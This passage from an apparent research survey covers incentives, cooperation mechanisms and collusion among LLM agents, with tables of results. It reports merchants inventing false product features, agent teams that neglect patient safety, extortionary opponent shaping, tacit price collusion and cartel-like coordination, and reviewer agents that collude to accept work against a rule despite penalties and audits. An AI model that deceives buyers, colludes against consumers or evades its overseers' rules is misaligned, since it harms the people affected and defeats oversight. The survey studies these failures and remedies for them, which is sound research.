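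The same models behaved differently when a copy of the model played the partner. In this version, if its partner checks, an agent does better by not checking once the fee exceeds 0.15, but both are better off if both check at any fee below 0.30. Sol checked 98.9% of the time at a fee of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. It therefore stopped checking near 0.30, where the pair no longer benefits, which is well above the 0.15 at which a self-interested agent would stop. Fable checked only 55.6% of the time when checking was free and 5.6% at a fee of 0.15, and its teams never succeeded. Whether points work as an incentive thus depends on the set-up as well as the model, so a designer has to test the actual task.

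### Reward in training

Training reward can change behaviour more reliably, but it reinforces whatever raised the score in training. Malenfant used a method called GEPA, which repeatedly has a model rewrite its own prompt to increase a score. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. GEPA doesn't change the model's weights, but the same problem applies to any training on results.

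Malenfant had built the game so that the option with the highest listed value was always the unsafe one. The new prompts told the agents to skip it and take the next best. Success with these prompts fell to 12.5% when he removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. With the original prompt, Muse's success rates in those two versions were 89.1% and 100%. The score had rewarded safe choices, which Muse could make during training without checking.

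His remedy, CREDIT, generates cases that look identical but differ in which options are unsafe. It credits a check only if checking improves the result in every case, after subtracting the cost of the check. Prompts trained this way kept the agents checking under all three arrangements. Teams of Muse and Opus succeeded almost every time, though smaller models often failed to use the warnings they received. A contract that rewards results therefore needs training cases in which the shortcut fails, much as Carroll's principal allows for actions it doesn't know about.

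### Reputation in a marketplace

Sometimes the principal can't verify even the result. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace in which LLM merchants write product listings and can invent features to attract buyers. Under competitive pressure, between 63% and 80% of the features they added were false, even when the prompt told them to be honest. The platform never learns which claims are true. It sees only complaints, some of them mistaken, and lowers a seller's rating by

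$$c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\,D-\tau),$$

where D is the complaint rate, r the current rating between 0 and 1, and c the overall severity.

The allowance τ protects honest sellers. In the experiments, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake and τ was 7.5%, so an honest seller normally lost nothing. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty 4.6 times as severe for a seller with a perfect rating as for one with the lowest rating. Buyers trust highly rated sellers and are slower to notice their false claims, so each lie produces fewer complaints. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a constant penalty with no allowance.

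The penalty protects buyers even if merchants ignore it, because merchants with low ratings get fewer customers. To test whether it also made merchants more honest, Yang and colleagues ran 30 merchants for six rounds with each of four models. The penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants fabricated. They fabricated less only when those whose scores had dropped also received a note to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them. With the note kept in memory, the share of added features that were false fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

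Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. They rule out the possibility that any reminder would have worked, because a neutral note sent at the same times had no effect. But they also report that a note sent in every round made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty. This suggests that the wording of the note causes much of the honesty and the penalty mainly determines which merchants receive the note. An owner who cares about sales might respond to the penalty by changing the merchant's prompt, but the experiment didn't include owners.

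### Shirking without a conflict of interest

Agents can neglect shared work even when none of them gains from doing so. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model and pursuing the same goals. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

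Programs built by teams of Mythos Preview agents caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Team members often finished their own part without testing the whole program, and they were less likely to fix harm when they noticed it. The table compares other set-ups with the basic team. It shows the gain in sepsis cases caught, in percentage points averaged over models, and how much of that gain disappears after controlling for testing, discovery and attempted repairs.

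| Set-up | Gain over the basic team | Share explained by these behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one programmer with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change anyone's code. The specification seems instead to have made each agent more cautious in its own part. Neither having agents review each other's work nor telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety reliably closed the gap. The explanation is weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

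A safety lead's success doesn't by itself rule out an incentive problem, because contract theory also favours giving the job to one agent. Dütting and colleagues show that the smallest share of a project's value that keeps a team member working is the cost of its effort divided by how much that effort raises the chance of success. Suppose a project succeeds only if someone catches a fault, each checker catches it half the time, and checking costs each of them 0.1% of the project's value. A single checker needs a share of 0.2%. If eight agents check independently, each one's work matters only when the other seven miss the fault, so each needs 25.6%. Together they would need more than twice the project's value.

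The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* shared one goal and had no private payoff to protect, which is the better evidence that unclear responsibility was the problem. Training may still have taught them to avoid work outside their assignment, which would act like a cost of effort. In Malenfant's game, by contrast, only one agent can check each case, so responsibility is clear. The private payoff varies, and a larger share of the reward got Sol to check. The sepsis teams had no share to raise, and giving one agent both the job and the authority to do it helped most. A developer whose agents neglect shared work can try the two remedies separately, first naming a responsible agent without changing any payoffs, then raising the payoff for a safe result without changing any agent's role.

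## Mechanisms that sustain cooperation in social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, players have reasons to act selfishly, but all of them would do better if nobody did. Game theory shows that a designer can get self-interested players to cooperate by letting them play repeatedly, see each other's past behavior, hand their decisions to a mediator, or sign contracts. LLM agents use some of these methods much better than others, and part of their cooperation doesn't depend on incentives.

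### Repetition and patience

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The version below has the same structure as the pricing game, but its payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is again the dominant action in a single round, so two self-interested players earn 1 each. Suppose instead that they play repeatedly and value a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. This discount factor can reflect impatience or the chance of another round.

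Suppose B follows the unforgiving rule from the pricing game, which theorists call grim trigger, and defects forever once someone has defected. If A always cooperates, it earns 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If A defects, it earns 5 now and at most 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting 5.4. In general, if T is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection, the threshold is

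$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

The threat is credible because defecting is the best reply to a player who will defect forever. Below the threshold, no threat can sustain permanent cooperation. Grim trigger already holds a defector to 1 per round, and no punishment can be harsher because a player can always secure at least that much by defecting. Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because permanent defection remains an equilibrium however patient the players are.

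### What reputation, mediation and contracts change

With a reputation system, players meet a new partner each round but can see that partner's record. The victim of a defection may never meet the defector again, so later partners have to punish the defector. The record must show whom a player faced as well as the player's own moves, so that later partners can punish defection against cooperators but not against known defectors.

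A mediator is a third party to whom players can delegate their choice. It announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for the one who delegates if only one does. Suppose the players are A and B. If B delegates, A earns 3 by delegating too, 1 by defecting on its own and 0 by cooperating on its own. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for A, which is A's best move anyway. A therefore never does worse by delegating than by choosing on its own.

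A contract adds binding payments between the players. Suppose anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 3. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector earns 3 instead of 0, so cooperation is better whatever the other player does. Unlike the hidden-effort contracts of the previous section, this one works only if someone can verify the players' actions.

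*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if some outcome is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the original game, adding any one of the four mechanisms creates an equilibrium that achieves it. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of further rounds, and reputation needs records that include the partners' histories. Non-binding messages and recommendations can't create a cooperative equilibrium in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, because they leave the payoffs unchanged and defection stays dominant.

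### Shared resources and sanctions

In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, groups of LLM agents drew on a shared resource that would collapse if they took too much. Most models exhausted it, often in the first step, and even the best model sustained it in no more than 54% of runs. Stronger models did better, which suggested that poor reasoning caused the failures.

A 2025 study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found contrary evidence. Its agents could contribute to a common pool that benefited everyone equally, and could join an institution whose members could punish free-riders. Conventional models overwhelmingly joined, and free-riding fell. Most reasoning models stayed out, contributed less, and earned lower payoffs individually and as a group.

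### Six models under four mechanisms

*CoopEval* compared the mechanisms on the same models and games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played four dilemmas:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 and the cheaper one gains at the other's expense
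- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns
- a public goods game, in which three players can contribute to a pot that grows by half and that all three share equally

The prompts gave the actions neutral labels and told each model to maximise its own points. The models played in every combination, making more than 50,000 decisions. Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, well above the 50% threshold for sustaining cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Players could see the last three rounds. Under mediation and contracts, every player proposed a design, the players voted, and they then played under the winning design.

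The table shows each model's average payoff against the whole mix of models, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All | Claude | Gemini, reasoning | Gemini, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 14 | −13 | 9 |
| Repetition | 59 | 62 | 63 | 65 | 59 | 50 | 54 |
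| Reputation, own record only | 32 | 38 | 28 | 20 | 33 | 34 | 40 |
| Reputation, with partners' records | 23 | 27 | 15 | 9 | 28 | 26 | 32 |
| Mediation | 70 | 86 | 87 | 85 | 76 | 24 | 58 |
| Contracts | 80 | 56 | 106 | 114 | 83 | 45 | 78 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions and paid for it. Contracts worked best overall, although Claude did poorly in the public goods game, where it earned less than if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice under contracts. (Scores above 100 are possible because contracts move points between players.)

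Mediation worked about as well as contracts for the strongest models but badly for GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the dominant action but still randomised, to "stay unpredictable". Repetition recovered 77% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma and 89% in the trust game, but only about a third in the other two games. One of those is the public goods game, where players can't punish one free-rider without also hurting the third player.

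Reputation was the weakest mechanism. The theorem relies on players seeing their partners' histories, but the models earned less when they saw them. The models also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, whereas the theory relies on players rewarding a good record. In the prisoner's dilemma with own records only, cutting the chance of another round from 90% to 70% raised the average score from 32 to 54, although a good reputation is less valuable when fewer rounds are likely to follow.

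Tewolde and colleagues then asked whether cooperation would survive if users switched to whichever models earned most. They started with equal shares of all six models and repeatedly increased the shares of those with higher payoffs, much as multiplicative weights does with actions. After 1,000 steps, the average score had risen to 99 under repetition and to 100 under mediation and contracts. Without a mechanism it fell to 2. (They couldn't run this simulation for reputation, where partners keep changing.)

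Under these mechanisms, the models that cooperated with each other also earned the most. But the simulation changed only how common each model was, not how each model behaved, so the results can't show whether a model trained to earn more would learn a profitable form of defection that none of the six used.

### High-stakes scenarios

*CoopEval* used bare payoffs and neutral labels. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead contains 1,535 realistic scenarios based on a public catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister and a rival each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios to match six kinds of two-player game. Fifteen models then advised each side separately, without learning anything about the other side's adviser.

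A pair of choices counted as a success if it produced the highest total payoff. When the same model advised both sides, their choices failed in 39% of cases on average. The table gives the success rate by game.

| Game | Scenarios | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination (any match is equally good) | 180 | 80% |
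| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual cooperation in 98% of scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Average success was 6 points lower when different models advised the two sides than when one model advised both, and 13 points lower in the prisoner's dilemma. Cobben and colleagues could calculate this from existing answers because the advisers had no information about each other. Cooperative models lost the most, because a model that nearly always cooperates will almost always reach mutual cooperation with a copy of itself but not with a likely defector. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 21 points, while Grok gained 4. Mixed pairs did better only in battle of the sexes, where two copies of the same model often recommend opposite options.

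Cobben and colleagues also tested six models with five mechanisms, each represented by a sentence or two added to the prompt. The other side might send a message about its plans or make a binding commitment, a mediator might recommend an action, or the model's own side might face a penalty for defecting or receive a payment for cooperating. All five raised the success rate from a baseline of 62%, with gains ranging from 3 percentage points for the other side's commitment to 31 for the mediator.

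This mediator is much weaker than the one in *CoopEval*. It only recommends an action, which the researchers chose to match the best joint outcome, and it can't act for the players or change their payoffs. Such advice can help players settle on one equilibrium when a game has several, but a self-interested player in a prisoner's dilemma should ignore it. The models can't have ignored it. Prisoner's dilemmas make up almost a third of the scenarios, so an overall success rate of 93% is possible only if more than three quarters of those dilemmas ended in mutual cooperation. The models cooperated without the change in incentives through which a mediator is supposed to produce cooperation, probably because they tend to follow advice from a trusted source.

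In Chicken, by contrast, the models did respond to incentives. Each side learned that the other had promised or committed to swerve, and the best reply to that is to go straight, so both sides often did. Crashes rose from 6% of cases to 26% with messages and 38% with commitments.

### Incentives or agreeableness

A model may cooperate because the mechanism gives it an incentive to or because its training made it agreeable. The *CoopEval* results support the incentive explanation, at least for the newer models, which defected without a mechanism and cooperated with one. They also mostly cited their own payoff in their written reasoning. But a mechanism's description might itself prompt a model to cooperate, and the odd response to a shorter future under the reputation mechanism doesn't fit an agent that calculates its payoff from cooperating.

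Cooperation can depend heavily on how a game is presented. When Cobben and colleagues gave 14 of the models the same games as bare payoff tables instead of scenarios, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50% to about 3%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it fell from 98% to zero. The payoffs were the same, so the stories must have caused the difference. The stories mention harm to patients, voters and workers that doesn't appear in the two players' payoffs, and the models may have cooperated because they care about such harm, not merely because they are agreeable.

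An experimenter can separate the explanations by changing the incentives until defection earns more than cooperation, then checking whether the model still cooperates. The prompt should state that the partner is a program that plays grim trigger, so that the model doesn't have to guess its partner's intentions. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a self-interested agent should cooperate when the chance of another round is above 50% and defect when it is below. An agreeable agent will also cooperate at 20%. *CoopEval* varied this chance only between 70% and 90% and found that it made little difference under repetition. This result is consistent with theory, since the whole range is above the threshold, but it doesn't show how models behave below 50%.

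A model might defect simply because the game is likely to end soon, without weighing the payoffs. The experimenter should therefore also keep the chance of another round at 80% and raise P, the payoff from mutual defection. The threshold is then 2/(5 − P), which exceeds 0.8 once P exceeds 2.5. At P = 2.8, mutual cooperation is still better for both players, but the punishment for defecting is too mild to sustain it.

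The other mechanisms allow similar tests.

| Change to the mechanism | Self-interested agent | Agreeable agent |
|---|---|---|
| The contract's payment falls from 3 to 0.5 | defects | cooperates |
| The mediator cooperates for anyone who delegates, even if the other player doesn't | refuses to delegate | delegates |
| An adviser recommends cooperation in a one-round game | defects | cooperates |

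Defection is informative only where theory rules out cooperation or makes cooperation dominant. In an ordinary repeated game above the threshold, two defectors may have settled into the equilibrium in which both defect. An experimenter should also run a version of the adviser test in which the adviser recommends the action that is worse for everyone, to identify models that are obedient rather than cooperative.

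Agreeable agents cooperate even where no mechanism exists, but a selfish partner can exploit them, as GPT-4o's losses show. Self-interested agents are harder to exploit, but they stop cooperating when the chance of meeting again drops or a contract becomes unenforceable.

### Opponent shaping

When agents keep learning, each can also influence what the others learn, which researchers call opponent shaping. An ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma two such learners usually end up defecting. A shaper accounts for how its current moves will change its partner's later behaviour.

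Shaping can be exploitative. Suppose a player cooperates 90% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates earns 2.7 per round on average, one that always defects earns about 1, and one that alternates earns 2.3. The partner therefore learns to cooperate, but it earns less than the shaper, which gets 3.2. Theorists call such strategies extortion.

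In the experiment by Garcia Segura and colleagues, one Gemma model exploited its opponent in this way and drove the opponent's payoff down to 0.10. They also tried a benevolent version, with a payoff table that made mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome. Two ordinary learners again ended in mutual defection, earning 1 each. When the shaper played an ordinary learner, every run reached mutual cooperation, and the ordinary learner earned 2.86. In both versions, the shaping acted on the opponent's weights.

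*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) used shaping to train agents that reciprocate. It first confirmed that ordinary reinforcement learning makes several open LLMs greedy in three dilemmas, even though they start out fairly cooperative. The trained agents could then exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that cooperated too readily. *CoopEval* leaves out this kind of pressure because its population consists of fixed models.

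Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes the training signal. An advantage Aₜ measures how much better a player did after its move in round t than it would on average. Ordinary training reinforces player 1's moves in proportion to its own advantage. The new method uses

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k,$$

where γ is the discount factor and β measures how sensitive the opponent is to its payoffs, on the assumption that it is a quantal responder. If player 1 has done well recently, the sum is positive, and training reinforces moves that also help player 2. If player 1 has done badly, the sum is negative, and training reinforces moves that hurt player 2. The agent thus learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment.

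Agents trained this way cooperated with each other and resisted greedy partners. When Piche and colleagues froze such an agent and trained an ordinary learner against it, the learner couldn't exploit it and moved towards cooperation. Here again the shaping happens through weights, both when the agent acquires its strategy and when the learner responds to it. The method needs access to the other player's rewards during training, but not afterwards.

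Shaping can also work through in-context learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied this with small sequence models, not LLMs. Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learner and half against simple random strategies. It wasn't told which it was facing, so it had to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it.

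Weis and colleagues first trained agents only against the simple strategies, and these agents learned to find the best response within a game. This made them open to extortion, and a new agent trained against a frozen copy of one learned to extort it. When two extortionists then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within a game and then, through weight updates, across games. Agents trained in the full mixture also ended up cooperating. They defected if they trained only against each other or knew from the start whom they were facing, because they then had no reason to learn within the game.

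Weis and colleagues suggest that training LLMs against varied partners could produce cooperation in the same way. A partner can shape a deployed agent with fixed weights only through the transcript, and the influence ends when the transcript leaves the prompt. The influence can last if the developer later finetunes the model on such transcripts.

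## Collusion among learning agents

When the players are rival sellers, their cooperation harms their buyers. Antitrust law mostly targets explicit agreements to fix prices, but sellers can also keep prices high without one if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. Simple learning algorithms can learn it by trial and error. LLM agents reach similar prices much faster, though probably for a somewhat different reason.

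### Competitive and monopoly prices

Most of the studies below use a market in which firms sell similar products and customers can also choose to buy nothing. In a common version, firm i charges pᵢ and sells

$$q_i=100\,\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1+\sum_j e^{(2-p_j)/0.25}}$$

units, where the sum covers all firms and the 1 stands for buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the firm's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. The table shows three outcomes with two firms.

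| Prices | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

The competitive benchmark is a price of 1.47, the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The monopoly benchmark is 1.925, the price a single owner of both firms would charge. At the monopoly price, either firm gains by undercutting the other, as in the earlier pricing game.

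### How Q-learners come to punish undercutting

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learners set prices against each other repeatedly in a market of this kind. When an algorithm charges price a in situation s (the prices from recent rounds), earns profit π and moves to situation s′, its estimate Q(s, a) of what the price is worth becomes

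$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr],$$

where α is the learning rate and δ the discount factor.

Suppose δ is 0.95, both firms charge 1.925, and A undercuts to 1.66. If both then charge the competitive price for one round before returning to 1.925, A gains about 7 from the undercut and loses about 11 in the next round. After enough repetitions, A's estimate for undercutting falls below its estimate for holding the price. If B never reacted, A would learn to undercut instead.

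The algorithms settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. They responded to a price cut with a few rounds of low prices, then gradually raised prices back to the earlier level. Nobody had instructed them to collude, and they could not communicate. With three or four firms, the effect was weaker but still substantial.

Calvano and colleagues stress that high prices alone don't prove collusion. In an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, algorithms without memory restricted output even more than algorithms with memory. An algorithm that can't remember a price cut can't punish it, so those high prices probably came from a failure to find the best response.

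### Objections to the Q-learning result

Q-learning is slow because each algorithm updates only one estimate per round. With two firms, 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, there are 225 possible situations, and each algorithm must learn an estimate for every price in every situation, or 3,375 in total. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, behaviour took hundreds of thousands of rounds to stabilise, and 100,000 rounds would take 274 years at one price change a day. Prices began to rise well before behaviour stabilised.

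*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites work by Eschenbaum and co-authors in which collusion between Q-learners proved fragile when they faced new rivals, because each had fitted its policy to its training partner. A firm could hardly count on its competitor having trained against the same algorithm.

Others doubt that the high prices reflect punishment. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, reviews studies that attribute them to insufficient exploration or to the design of the learning rule. In one, prices depended on whether the algorithm also learned from what other prices would have earned. Lee also cites evidence from outside simulations that margins at pairs of competing petrol stations in Germany increased once both used pricing software, but not when only one did.

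### Language models in the same market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024, updated August 2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learners with LLM agents, which need no training in the market. In every round, each agent sees up to 100 past rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it wrote to itself in the previous round. The researchers prompt it to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion, retaliation, or that the rival is also a program. The main experiment used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it was the only seller.

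Fish and colleagues tested two prompts that differed only in a few lines, each in 21 runs of 300 rounds. In one, they repeated that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". With this prompt, profits came close to the monopoly level, and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. In the other, they mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. With that prompt, the average price was 1.69 and profit was 28.6, about 55% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly profit.

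Agents with the first prompt also answered "yes" 20 times out of 20 when asked whether undercutting usually sells more, so the difference did not come from knowledge. The wording seems to have changed what they paid attention to. An instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken any threat of retaliation, left the average price at 1.69. Agents with this instruction were 1.7 times as likely to write about price wars.

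In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort and the profitability prompt. The average price was 1.79, still above the competitive level. The average profit was 27.2, so the firms captured about 43% of the possible profit gain over competition. GPT-4 had captured nearly all of it with the same prompt.

Prompt wording also affected profits in auctions. Two GPT-4 agents with the same value for an item bid in repeated first-price auctions, where both bidding their full value is an equilibrium. When told that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents each earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value. When told that higher bids win more often, they each earned only 0.6%. They could have earned at most 50% each, by both bidding zero.

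### Does the fear of price wars keep prices high?

Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans to find out why the agents kept prices high. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were about avoiding one. The researchers then reset past games to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, which is small relative to the monopoly markup of about 0.92. Inserting a plan to undercut lowered the price by 0.038. Both changes also erased the agent's other notes, but because the prices moved in opposite directions, the inserted text must have mattered.

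Calvano's account also requires agents to punish price cuts, so Fish and colleagues measured how each agent responded to its rival's last price. With the profitability prompt, when a rival cut its price by 0.10, the agent cut its own by about 0.01 on average, and about half of any change carried over into the next round. With the undercutting prompt, the response was about a fifth as large and barely distinguishable from zero.

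Fish and colleagues interpret this as a reward-punishment scheme. The direction of the response fits that interpretation, but the average response is too small to deter a price cut. If both firms charge 1.925 and A permanently lowers its price to 1.66, then by these estimates B eventually lowers its price by only about 0.05, and A earns about 39 per round instead of 34. The estimates describe ordinary play, so the agents may react more harshly to a large, sudden cut. An experimenter could test this by forcing such a cut in the middle of a game.

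| | Q-learners | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Hundreds of thousands of rounds to stabilise | High prices within 300 rounds |
| What changes during play | The estimated value of each price | The record and notes in the prompt |
| Response to a price cut | Several rounds of punishment, then a gradual return | A small average cut that fades |
| Effect of instructions | None, since they receive none | A few words shift prices substantially |
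| Unfamiliar rival | Collusion tends to break down | Prices often stay high |

LLM agents may not need to learn to set high prices. In a pilot with GPT-6-Luna, using the same market and Fish and colleagues' profitability prompt, Cahyono found that new agents opened near the highest price the prompt allowed, above the monopoly level. Replacing one firm in a colluding pair with a new agent therefore raised prices. If two agents start with high prices and rarely try lower ones, prices stay high even if neither would have punished a cut. The high prices in the Q-learning studies therefore carry over to LLM agents, but the mechanism carries over only in part. Worry about price wars raises LLM agents' prices, but the evidence that they punish price cuts is weak.

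### Markets with several models

Lee tested four inexpensive models with little or no reasoning: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. In each market, four firms competed over 200 rounds. Either one model ran all four firms, two models ran two each, or four models ran one each. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

When all firms ran the same model, Claude captured 79% of the possible gain over competitive profits, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none of it because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that too many customers stopped buying.

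Mixing models didn't reliably lower collusion. Mixed markets were more collusive than their members' single-model markets when they included Gemini, which opened at the highest price, and less collusive when they included Claude, which followed its rivals' prices down. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT firms were enough to stop any market from settling.

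Gemini raised the price for everyone but earned less from the increase than Claude or DeepSeek did in the same market, because they priced a few cents below Gemini and took its customers. Once a market had settled, Gemini cut its price after a new undercut only about one time in five. Lee compares this pattern to price leadership, an older theory in which one firm sets a high price and the firms that follow it collect most of the benefit. Gemini's infrequent price cuts are also further evidence against punishment as the main explanation, since a firm that ignores about four out of five undercuts deters very few of them.

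Fish and colleagues saw a similar pattern when two GPT-4 agents had different prompts. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the profitability prompt charged more than its rival and earned less. Cahyono reports that in a study by Keppo and co-authors, collusion also persisted between LLMs of different sizes, but not between an LLM and a Q-learner.

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in its experiments with groups of Claude agents. It warns that harmless quirks in individual agents can add up to unwanted outcomes. According to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese summary by 冷眸 (2026), the agents colluded on prices through public signals, without communicating directly. The summary also states that agents built on the same model behave very similarly.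 Such agents could interpret a public price the same way and settle on it without a threat of retaliation.

Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which LLMs running simulated vending machines colluded through the communication channels available to them. *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, by Tangermann, quotes one agent as saying "My pricing coordination worked!"

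### Warnings, damages and new competitors

Telling agents not to collude reduces collusion less than changing what they earn. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat Fish and colleagues' experiment and tested three remedies. Prices were lower from the outset than with GPT-4. They were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profitability prompt, and averaged slightly below that level with the undercutting prompt.

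A warning in the prompt reduced high prices but did not eliminate them. Under the profitability prompt, charging firms for expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level. Garra based this remedy on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a cartel faces some chance of detection. In this model, damages lower the price the cartel eventually settles on because they grow with the overcharge, while a fixed fine leaves that price unchanged.

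The strongest remedy was adding a firm that priced at random. This pushed prices below the competitive equilibrium for a market that includes such a firm. Garra describes the evidence as preliminary.

Lee reports a similar contrast from a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors, in which firms chose quantities instead of prices. An external enforcement system reduced collusion, but a ban written into the prompt did not.

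### Collusion that outlives its incentive

Garra's damages suggest that LLM agents respond to payoffs. Cahyono shows that they may stop responding to them once they have settled into a practice. In this experiment, two agents check computer programs for bugs and then judge each other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, which has at least 2,000 characters, but messages can't exceed 200 characters, so an agent can obey the rule only by rejecting the work. But every correct verdict earns 10 points, so accepting usually earns more points.

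Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its transcript and resumed it under different conditions. The experiment used 15 transcripts from each of three models. The table shows the percentage of later episodes that were collusive.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
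| Reward stops, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty for accepting, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, memory wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the reward stops, both verdicts earn nothing, so a payoff maximiser has no reason to prefer either. The penalty is a harder test because it gives the agent a reason to reject. If the partner's work is correct 90% of the time, accepting earns 9 − 10 = −1 on average and rejecting earns 1. The DeepSeek and Gemini pairs still colluded in more than 80% of episodes, even though the audit message named the violation. Had they seen only a lower reward, they might have needed more than four episodes to work out why.

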